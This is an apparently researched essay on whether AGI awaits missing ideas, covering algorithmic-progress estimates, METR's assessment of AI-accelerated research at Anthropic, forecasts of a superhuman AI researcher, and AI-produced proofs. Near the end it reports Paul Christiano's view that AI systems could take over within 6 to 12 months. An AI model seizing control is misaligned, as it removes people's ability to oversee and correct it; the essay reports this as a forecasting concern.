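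The most important limitation is that AI has largely solved all of these problems. We can't find out which idea a problem needed until somebody solves it, so looking back at solved problems favours the ones that turned out to be easier. In his 2004 slides, McCarthy also said that a human-level system must be able to revise its own concepts in the light of experience, without depending on a person to do it. Sutton and Patel are still asking for something very similar.

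## How often do important ideas arrive?

If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, when it arrives depends partly on how often such ideas appear. The investor Paul Graham noticed that AI insiders believe AGI needs several new discoveries and that these will come, "based on the past rate" (quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*). That argument is sensible if anyone can measure the past rate. Researchers have tried to measure it by counting ideas and by tracking how much less computing power AI needs as its methods improve.

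### The Median Group's list of insights

In 2018 the Median Group, a small group that studies catastrophic risks, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI. It defined an insight as an advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. According to an early 2020s review of AI forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, the list was limited to discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 network design for processing sequences such as sentences. The total had grown at a roughly constant rate since 1945, so the group fitted a straight line to it and assumed that the line would continue.

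The model also requires an estimate of the share of necessary insights the field already has. The list can't show this, but users can enter their own guess. If the field found 90% of the insights in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, the rest should take about eight more years. If it found 50%, it should have the rest by about 2091, and if it found only 10%, by the 27th century.

Users who don't want to guess can choose a Pareto distribution, which assigns a substantial probability to very large numbers of missing insights. With this distribution, Epoch AI reports a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. It interpolated some of these figures. Its staff didn't find the model convincing, and gave it 3% of the total weight when they combined five such models.

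The bar for including a discovery on the list has less effect than one would expect on the estimated time until the missing ideas are found. A lower bar makes the list longer, so more insights are still to come, but they also arrive faster. If the extra entries are spread over the years in the same way as the original ones, the two effects cancel out.

The bigger problem is that people may not be able to apply the same bar to every decade. Few people in 2000 would have put LSTM on a list of AI's great discoveries, because it became widely used only in the 2010s. Any list probably leaves out some recent insights for the same reason, which would make the current rate look too low. Or the compilers may know recent work best and include too much of it. A straight line could result from both mistakes at once. Counting insights also gives each one equal weight, although AGI might depend on a single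 hard one.

### How to measure better methods

Counting important ideas requires somebody to judge each one. Researchers can avoid this by measuring algorithmic progress, which is how much computing power better methods save. If an old method needs 900 hours on a certain set of chips to reach a given score, and a new one needs 300, the gain is threefold.

Nobody can rerun every model in history, so researchers usually collect published models and record each one's release date, score and training compute. They can then pick a score and measure how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it has fallen. Or they can fit an equation that predicts the score from compute and date, and attribute whatever compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate technical progress, as the growth left over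 after accounting for labour and capital. The leftover includes everything the equation omits, such as better training data.

The best-known estimate for language models is by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). Using 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

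Even this wide interval may be too narrow. The equation relies on the assumption that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute, the equation can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

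Earlier work on other kinds of software suggested steady progress. In 2013 Katja Grace compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that in these areas, algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware, mostly through small improvements that added up fairly smoothly over the years. Grace warned that these figures were probably optimistic, since people tend to measure problems on which they are making progress. If progress in language models has also been smooth, the past rate should be a good guide to the near future.

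### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Ho's estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas produced this gain. They trained small networks with and without the best-known improvements of the period, such as better ways to adjust the weights and to represent the order of words. Most of these saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Combined improvements also achieved less than their separate results suggested. One set gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the individual gains would give 21.7-fold.

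The researchers then compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If we plot prediction error against compute on logarithmic scales, each design follows a nearly straight line, and the transformer's line is steeper. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute, even if nobody improves it further. Extrapolating the lines gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute, and 352-fold for an early type of transformer at 2023 levels.

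Changing how developers divided compute between model size and training text also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on making models bigger. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, and that all the changes whose benefit didn't depend on scale together produced a 2.6-fold gain.

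The three numbers multiply to about 3,360, allowing for rounding. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms to see how much each contributed. The transformer and the correction together give a 1,309-fold gain, and log 1,309 ÷ log 3,360 is 0.88. So these two changes account for 88% of the gain they reconstructed, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%.

These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extended the lines to 2023 models that used more than 100,000 times the compute of the LSTM runs. A small error in either slope would change the totals greatly. The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small, untested innovations could account for the gap. But the difference in slope is visible in the experiments themselves, and other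 researchers had also found a difference in slope between the same two designs in speech recognition.

If Gundlach and colleagues are even roughly right, a steady annual gain doesn't show a steady supply of ideas, because much of the gain came from companies spending more each year on the transformer, an idea from 2017. The measured rate also depends on which design is used for comparison. As mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of the network for each token, get larger, their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

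This also affects Genewein and colleagues' calculation, which multiplies a threefold annual gain from methods by separate gains from chips and investment. If the benefit of better methods depends on more compute, the gain from methods would shrink once spending stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing until developers have enough compute to use them.

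On this account, language modelling had one major new architecture and one important correction in about a decade. Two events are too few to estimate a reliable rate. The evidence is equally consistent with the next idea of that size arriving next year or in 15 years.

### Estimates from 2026

Newer estimates of how fast methods improve still vary. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published figures range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates below differ partly because they measure different things.

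| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The part they could trace to particular changes, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Progress shared by all developers, early 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.5× |
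| Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Public methods and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of progress, all around three- or fourfold a year, measure different things. One of them measures the cost of running models, which probably fell mainly because developers trained small models to imitate large ones.

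Mertens and colleagues fitted an equation to the scores of 809 models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using each model's compute, release period and developer. Over roughly a year and a half, progress shared across developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The annual figure in the table comes from this estimate. But most of the improvement at the frontier came from more compute, which grew about 5,000-fold for the top-scoring model in the same data. In their equation, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A model that scores 10% would therefore reach about 18% with a 7.5-fold gain and about 67% with a 5,000-fold one.

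Their results also show how noisy these estimates are. After allowing for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at the 10th. That gap is much larger than the shared progress the researchers were trying to measure.

Patel and Han instead ran an experiment that paired public training methods from different years with public text collections from different years, and tested the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, switching from 2019 data to 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, while switching from 2019 methods to 2025 methods gave only a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, using a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

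Progress described as "algorithmic" can come from selecting text more carefully, which people can do without learning anything new about intelligence. But Patel and Han point out that many changes to model design matter because they let developers train much larger models without the run failing, a benefit that tests on small models can't show. They also expect careful selection to help large models less, because large models have room for mediocre text as well as good text. The Freethink essay *There are no new ideas in AI* therefore goes too far when it credits only new datasets in its subtitle.

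None of these studies covers reinforcement learning properly, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pre-training compute. In *Two kinds of test-time scaling*, Tillman (2026) writes that long chains of thought learned through reinforcement learning probably sped up AI progress as a whole. If so, a single change again had a large effect, about seven years after the transformer.

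### More researchers, but harder problems

The past rate of important ideas is a poor guide to the future rate because the conditions for research have changed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites headcount growth at AI laboratories of roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Computing power helps people find ideas as well as use them. A group that can't afford large experiments may test a new design and reasonably reject it if its advantage shows only at large scale. AI systems also now do some of the research.

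The main reason to doubt that all this will produce ideas in proportion comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar productivity declines in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, put the overall decline at a halving roughly every 13 years.

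The Median Group's straight line fits this pattern. Far more people work on AI now than in the 1950s, so if the field still finds important insights at the same rate, each researcher finds far fewer on average. The list is too subjective to prove this, but it doesn't support the idea that ten times as many researchers would find ten times as many insights.

Hiring more researchers can make up for falling research productivity for a while. If productivity halves every 13 years, a field needs about 5.5% more researchers each year to keep up its pace. AI companies have been growing by about 140% a year, roughly 25 times as fast. Some of the new staff work in sales and support, and productivity may be falling faster in AI than in the economy as a whole. Even so, the number of researchers has probably grown quickly enough to speed up discovery. This growth can't last, because at that rate a workforce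 becomes 80 times as large in five years.

### Does a breakthrough narrow the search?

The new researchers may also be looking in the same places. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and measured how unevenly attention was spread over them with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets it all. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Researchers changed subfield 918,862 times, and more than half of those moves were into AI.

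Lu and colleagues also tried to track individual ideas by treating each noun as an idea. They counted a noun only if it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and considered it dead if it dropped out for three years. New nouns appeared faster after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, and each time the number in use rose towards a new ceiling. The number later fell below that ceiling in both cases, and it fell further after the transformer. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough draws people away from other approaches more completely, and so reduces the variety of ideas that could have been combined into the next breakthrough.

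There is fairly good evidence that research attention has narrowed, but part of the change may simply reflect AI's growing share of computer science papers, which rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. That growth would make computer science keywords more concentrated even if AI researchers' own interests were as varied as before.

The evidence that ideas are running out is much weaker. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) objects that researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and that much industrial research is never published. In the study's data, AI gained more new nouns than other fields after each breakthrough and lost fewer. Lu and colleagues themselves say the period since 2022 is too short for a definite claim about language models. A field may also be right to concentrate on one approach if that approach can still produce a lot of progress.

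Their results on peer review may matter more for missing ideas. In a sample of 73,089 reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgment fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. Even a tired reviewer can easily judge a paper that improves a transformer by 2%, because there are standard tests for that, but an unfamiliar proposal needs a reviewer who understands it, and such reviewers seem to be harder to find.

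### Ideas that had to wait

A good idea can also appear in print long before anyone knows how good it is. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns all over an image, to read handwritten digits. Most computer vision researchers kept using other methods until 2012, when AlexNet, a much larger network of the same kind, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published LSTM in 1997, and Google built its translation service on it in 2016. In Go, the main parts of Monte Carlo tree search were in print 13 years before anyone combined them.

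Researchers in language processing adopted the transformer sooner, within about a year of its publication in 2017, but few people understood how capable it could become until GPT-3 in 2020. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues help explain this delay, since the transformer's advantage over LSTMs was modest in small networks and enormous only in large ones. The measurements also suggest that some designs might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers usually test new designs at small scale first, so they would miss designs like these.

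The wait may be getting shorter, as these dates suggest. AlexNet needed fast graphics chips and a large collection of labelled photographs that did not exist in 1989, whereas a company today can test a promising design at large scale within months. But a list of recognised ideas can't include a paper from 2010 whose importance nobody has noticed yet, so the recent ideas on it will always seem to have caught on quickly.

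So an idea that AGI needs may already be in print. Researchers have so far tested two of the candidates described earlier mainly in networks much smaller than the leading language models. These are LeCun's 2022 proposal for predicting representations and continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues published in 2024. If either is the missing idea, someone still has to decide that it deserves a very expensive experiment, and that decision is harder to get when most of the field is busy with methods that already work.

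## Can AI systems find the missing ideas?

A promising design is less likely to stay neglected if AI can write the code, run the experiment and read the results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the frontier of AI ability "jagged", because agents still do some parts of research much worse than others. If they are good at the parts that lead to new ideas, discoveries could come much faster than they have in the past.

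### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

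Most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A pace near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Epoch AI's index treats a model's expected score on a benchmark as

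1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A program looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. If *a* is 1 and *C* is 2 points higher than *D*, it is 88%.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

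An index like this can include only tests that somebody knows how to score. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how well the findings apply to messier work. A model could improve quickly on the index without getting better at noticing when everyone in a field is asking the wrong question, which may be the first step toward finding some of the missing ideas.

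METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

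Anthropic's earlier statements are evidence against the suspicion that it is encouraging an impressive number before it sells shares to the public. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

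### From faster progress to a superhuman researcher

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra reasons that capabilities depend on both training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

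Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain in pace then takes four to nine times as much labour. Keeping up the new pace takes still more, because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

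The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's report to estimate dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same number, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, for a total of 1.72. They calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

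They then forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them now think this is likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This was a sudden change. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Their median dates for AI that could replace a company's human programmers ran from November 2027 to January 2030. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest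 progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The November forecast draws on several calculations:

| What the group extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
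| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because much of the data comes from one company over about a year.

The first calculation matters most for missing ideas. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments to pursue. The AI Futures model measures it in standard deviations among human researchers, and assumes that a researcher three standard deviations above the median picks experiments worth 3.7 times as much. Someone nine standard deviations above would then pick experiments worth 3.7³, or about 50, times as much, but the assumption is untested at that level because no such person has ever existed.

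According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI's taste in the model improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At double that pace, it would improve by six a year, so an AI that matched the median researcher today would be three standard deviations above the median in six months. The straight-line version gives a later date because it usually starts AI at a lower level. It assumes no further acceleration, so the group could reasonably call it cautious in that respect, but it does assume that taste keeps improving along with everything else.

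### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

Lifland and colleagues say the speed-up surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

When a model gives an observation such low odds, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Suppose the 4% was a fair estimate, and that METR would report a speed-up this large 50% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is real would be 0.04 × 0.5 ÷ (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1), or about 17%. That is probably too low, since the 4% came from a model that its makers now think was mistaken. But their February 2027 date depends on METR's estimate being right and on the rest of the model that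 failed to predict it.

Others were less surprised. Mowshowitz points out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold. Ryan Greenblatt, however, had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but soon objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that METR had ruled out faster growth only in training compute, not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. A week later, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli put AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

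Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, they said that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Tadepalli tested a more modest sevenfold figure on Greenblatt's model, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

A sevenfold gain in labour multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or 2.9. A company would have to lose 91% of its experiment compute to cancel that gain. If the sevenfold figure is right, Anthropic should prefer losing nine-tenths of its research chips to losing its best models, but Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree.

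OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. By Tadepalli's estimate, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, which was about a year old. In the same model, that corresponds to a labour speed-up of only 1.3-fold. These researchers work for a different company, but the comparison covers roughly the same period as METR's. OpenAI also asked what the AI is worth to them, which people may judge better than how many times faster it makes them. METR (2026) had warned in May that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

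Tadepalli sees another reason for doubt in Google DeepMind's recent progress. Its Gemini 4 models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI-assisted research were now the main source of progress, the company with the best internal models should be widening its lead.

These objections are stronger against the 80% than against the doubling. They also affect the forecast, because a company can copy an AI researcher at will but has to buy chips and find electricity for its experiments. Even in Greenblatt's model, ten times as much labour with the same experiment compute makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

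### Can a model tell a good research idea from a bad one?

Researchers have started to measure taste directly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher scored one at least two points higher than the other, on a scale of one to five.

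Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did about as well as chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimates by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when instructed not to. On 18 pairs written in answer to the same question, removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points.

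This doesn't look much like AI that already matches a median researcher, as AI does in the typical run of the AI Futures model that fits METR's estimate. But the test measures agreement with people rather than whether an idea works. The researchers often disagreed with each other too, and before the discussions they sided with another researcher's preference only 53% of the time. In most AI research, running the experiment eventually shows who was right, and developers could train a model on thousands of such results. Fable 5's score also rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and Baig and colleagues did not test the models released since the summer.

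Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. These patterns of use show where scientists find AI useful, but not whether its suggestions are good.

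### New ideas in mathematics

Mathematics is a better test of originality because a computer can check the result and experts know what people have already tried. An AI could succeed by following a person's plan, combining known methods in a new way, or inventing a theory. A single proof can involve all three.

Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on one line. Mathematicians had earlier shown this for a growing share of the zeros: more than a third in 1974, two-fifths in 1989 and five-twelfths in 2020. At that rate, refining the same methods was never going to reach all of them, so the proof probably needed something those methods lacked.

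It's harder to say who supplied the decisive idea. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This suggests that Alpöge used expert judgment to choose the direction and that Claude did most of the later work. The idea could have come from either of them or from their exchange.

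The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five days later there was a 76,000-line version, which computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed. To shrink more than 200-fold so quickly, the proof must have contained a lot of routine or repeated material. The shorter version gives people a better chance of finding any new concept it contains. Lean can't identify new concepts, because it checks only whether each step follows.

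OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is stronger evidence of a new idea. Multiplying two 2 × 2 tables of numbers the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Large *n* × *n* tables can be repeatedly split into four blocks, so his method multiplies them in about *n*^2.81 steps instead of *n*³, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. An AI can look for tricks like this by trial and error. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. A language model proposed programs, and a computer scored them. This was a real discovery, but it didn't require a new theory of multiplication.

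OpenAI's AI-generated proof settles how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, meaning that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 steps. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible one to be 2.

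There are two reasons to think this took more than recombining what people knew. First, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved in 2014 that a wide class of variations on the record-holding approach could never get below 2.3078, so any method that reaches 2.25 must lie outside that class. Second, OpenAI also proved that no method can do better than 2.25. Trying more tricks can't show this, because the proof has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of. Nobody had previously proved that the exponent was higher than 2.

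An AI system has very probably found at least one mathematical idea that people lacked. Outside researchers have since proved the faster method themselves, so people can understand that part and build on it. It is still unclear whether the idea will become a theory with uses elsewhere, as is often true for years after a human discovery.

AI research rarely provides such a clear target. Both mathematical problems were stated exactly, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Researchers can't yet state the problem of getting a model to learn a job as a person does in this way. Part of the missing idea may be a way to state it so that a machine can tell a good answer from a bad one.

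### Where the search could stall

Automated researchers would have solved some past problems quickly. The parts of Monte Carlo tree search existed for 13 years before anyone combined them, yet a program could have tested the combination by playing a few hundred games of Go. The transformer's advantage would also have been easy to detect, because it beat the older design even in small networks. If the next idea resembles these, thousands of agents searching old papers and trying unusual combinations might find it quickly.

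Other ideas might show no benefit until someone pays for a very large training run. More AI agents can't make such a run much cheaper, though better research judgment could reduce how many runs a company needs. Similarly, a learning method whose benefits appear only after six months on the job would be slow to test. Patel suggests testing how quickly an AI masters a new video game, which would help if success in the game predicts success at work.

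ronbodkin built a version of the AI Futures model around this problem, with help from Claude Fable 5.2. It separates two kinds of taste. One is judging whether a small result will hold up in a larger run, which AI can practise because the larger run gives an answer. The other is judging whether a better score means a more useful or original system, which is much harder to check. When both improve by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI better than top experts in June 2027. When the second kind improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029.

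If AI learns the harder kind of taste six times more slowly, the result comes only 20 months later, because gains elsewhere keep compounding. This weakens the case that poor taste will hold AI back for decades. But the short delay depends on taste improving gradually, with each small improvement bringing a little more progress.

Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear answers will be a bottleneck, and points out that METR's report doesn't cover this step. An AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack what it needs to master other work, such as data from outside the laboratory. Tom Reed, quoted by ronbodkin, thinks that for most fields other than coding, such data will become available only as people use AI throughout the economy. If so, the search would have to wait for businesses, schools and hospitals, which wouldn't move faster if a laboratory had more agents.

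Paul Christiano, who in 2016 thought it worth preparing for the possibility that AGI would need no fundamentally new ideas, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. A takeover that soon is plausible only if it doesn't require the missing ideas or if they can be found and tested quickly. A system doesn't have to learn like a good employee to be dangerous, so Christiano could be right about the risk even if Patel's video editor takes much longer to arrive.

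The hardest ideas to find through automated research are those where getting closer produces no measurable improvement. With DeepSeek's training method, the model learned nothing from questions it always got wrong. A search for a new principle could run into the same problem if every near miss scored as badly as a random guess. People have sometimes got past this by changing the question, but none of the measurements at Anthropic or OpenAI covers how well AI does that.

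## What dates do researchers give?

Researchers who run surveys about human-level AI usually ask when it will arrive, not what has to be invented first. Respondents' views on missing ideas influence the dates they give, but the dates don't show what those views are. The most cited dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### How the survey produces a date

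*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people invited to take part in the first edition replied. All of those invited had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to 18,459 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues. They offered each person $50 and got 2,778 responses, or 15%. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong opinions about it would be no more likely than others to take part. The sample is therefore probably less self-selected than AAAI's, although its members are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

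The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and judge whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would use them.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of the question. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half saw three dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and estimated how likely HLMI was by each one.

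The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that often describes waiting times well. It has two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. If the shape is 2 and the scale is *θ*, the chance that HLMI arrives within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/*θ*) × (1 + *t*/*θ*)

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 17 years and a 90% chance within 39 years. A curve with a scale of 10 matches these answers almost exactly. It also gives the chances for the years in between, such as 80% within 30 years.

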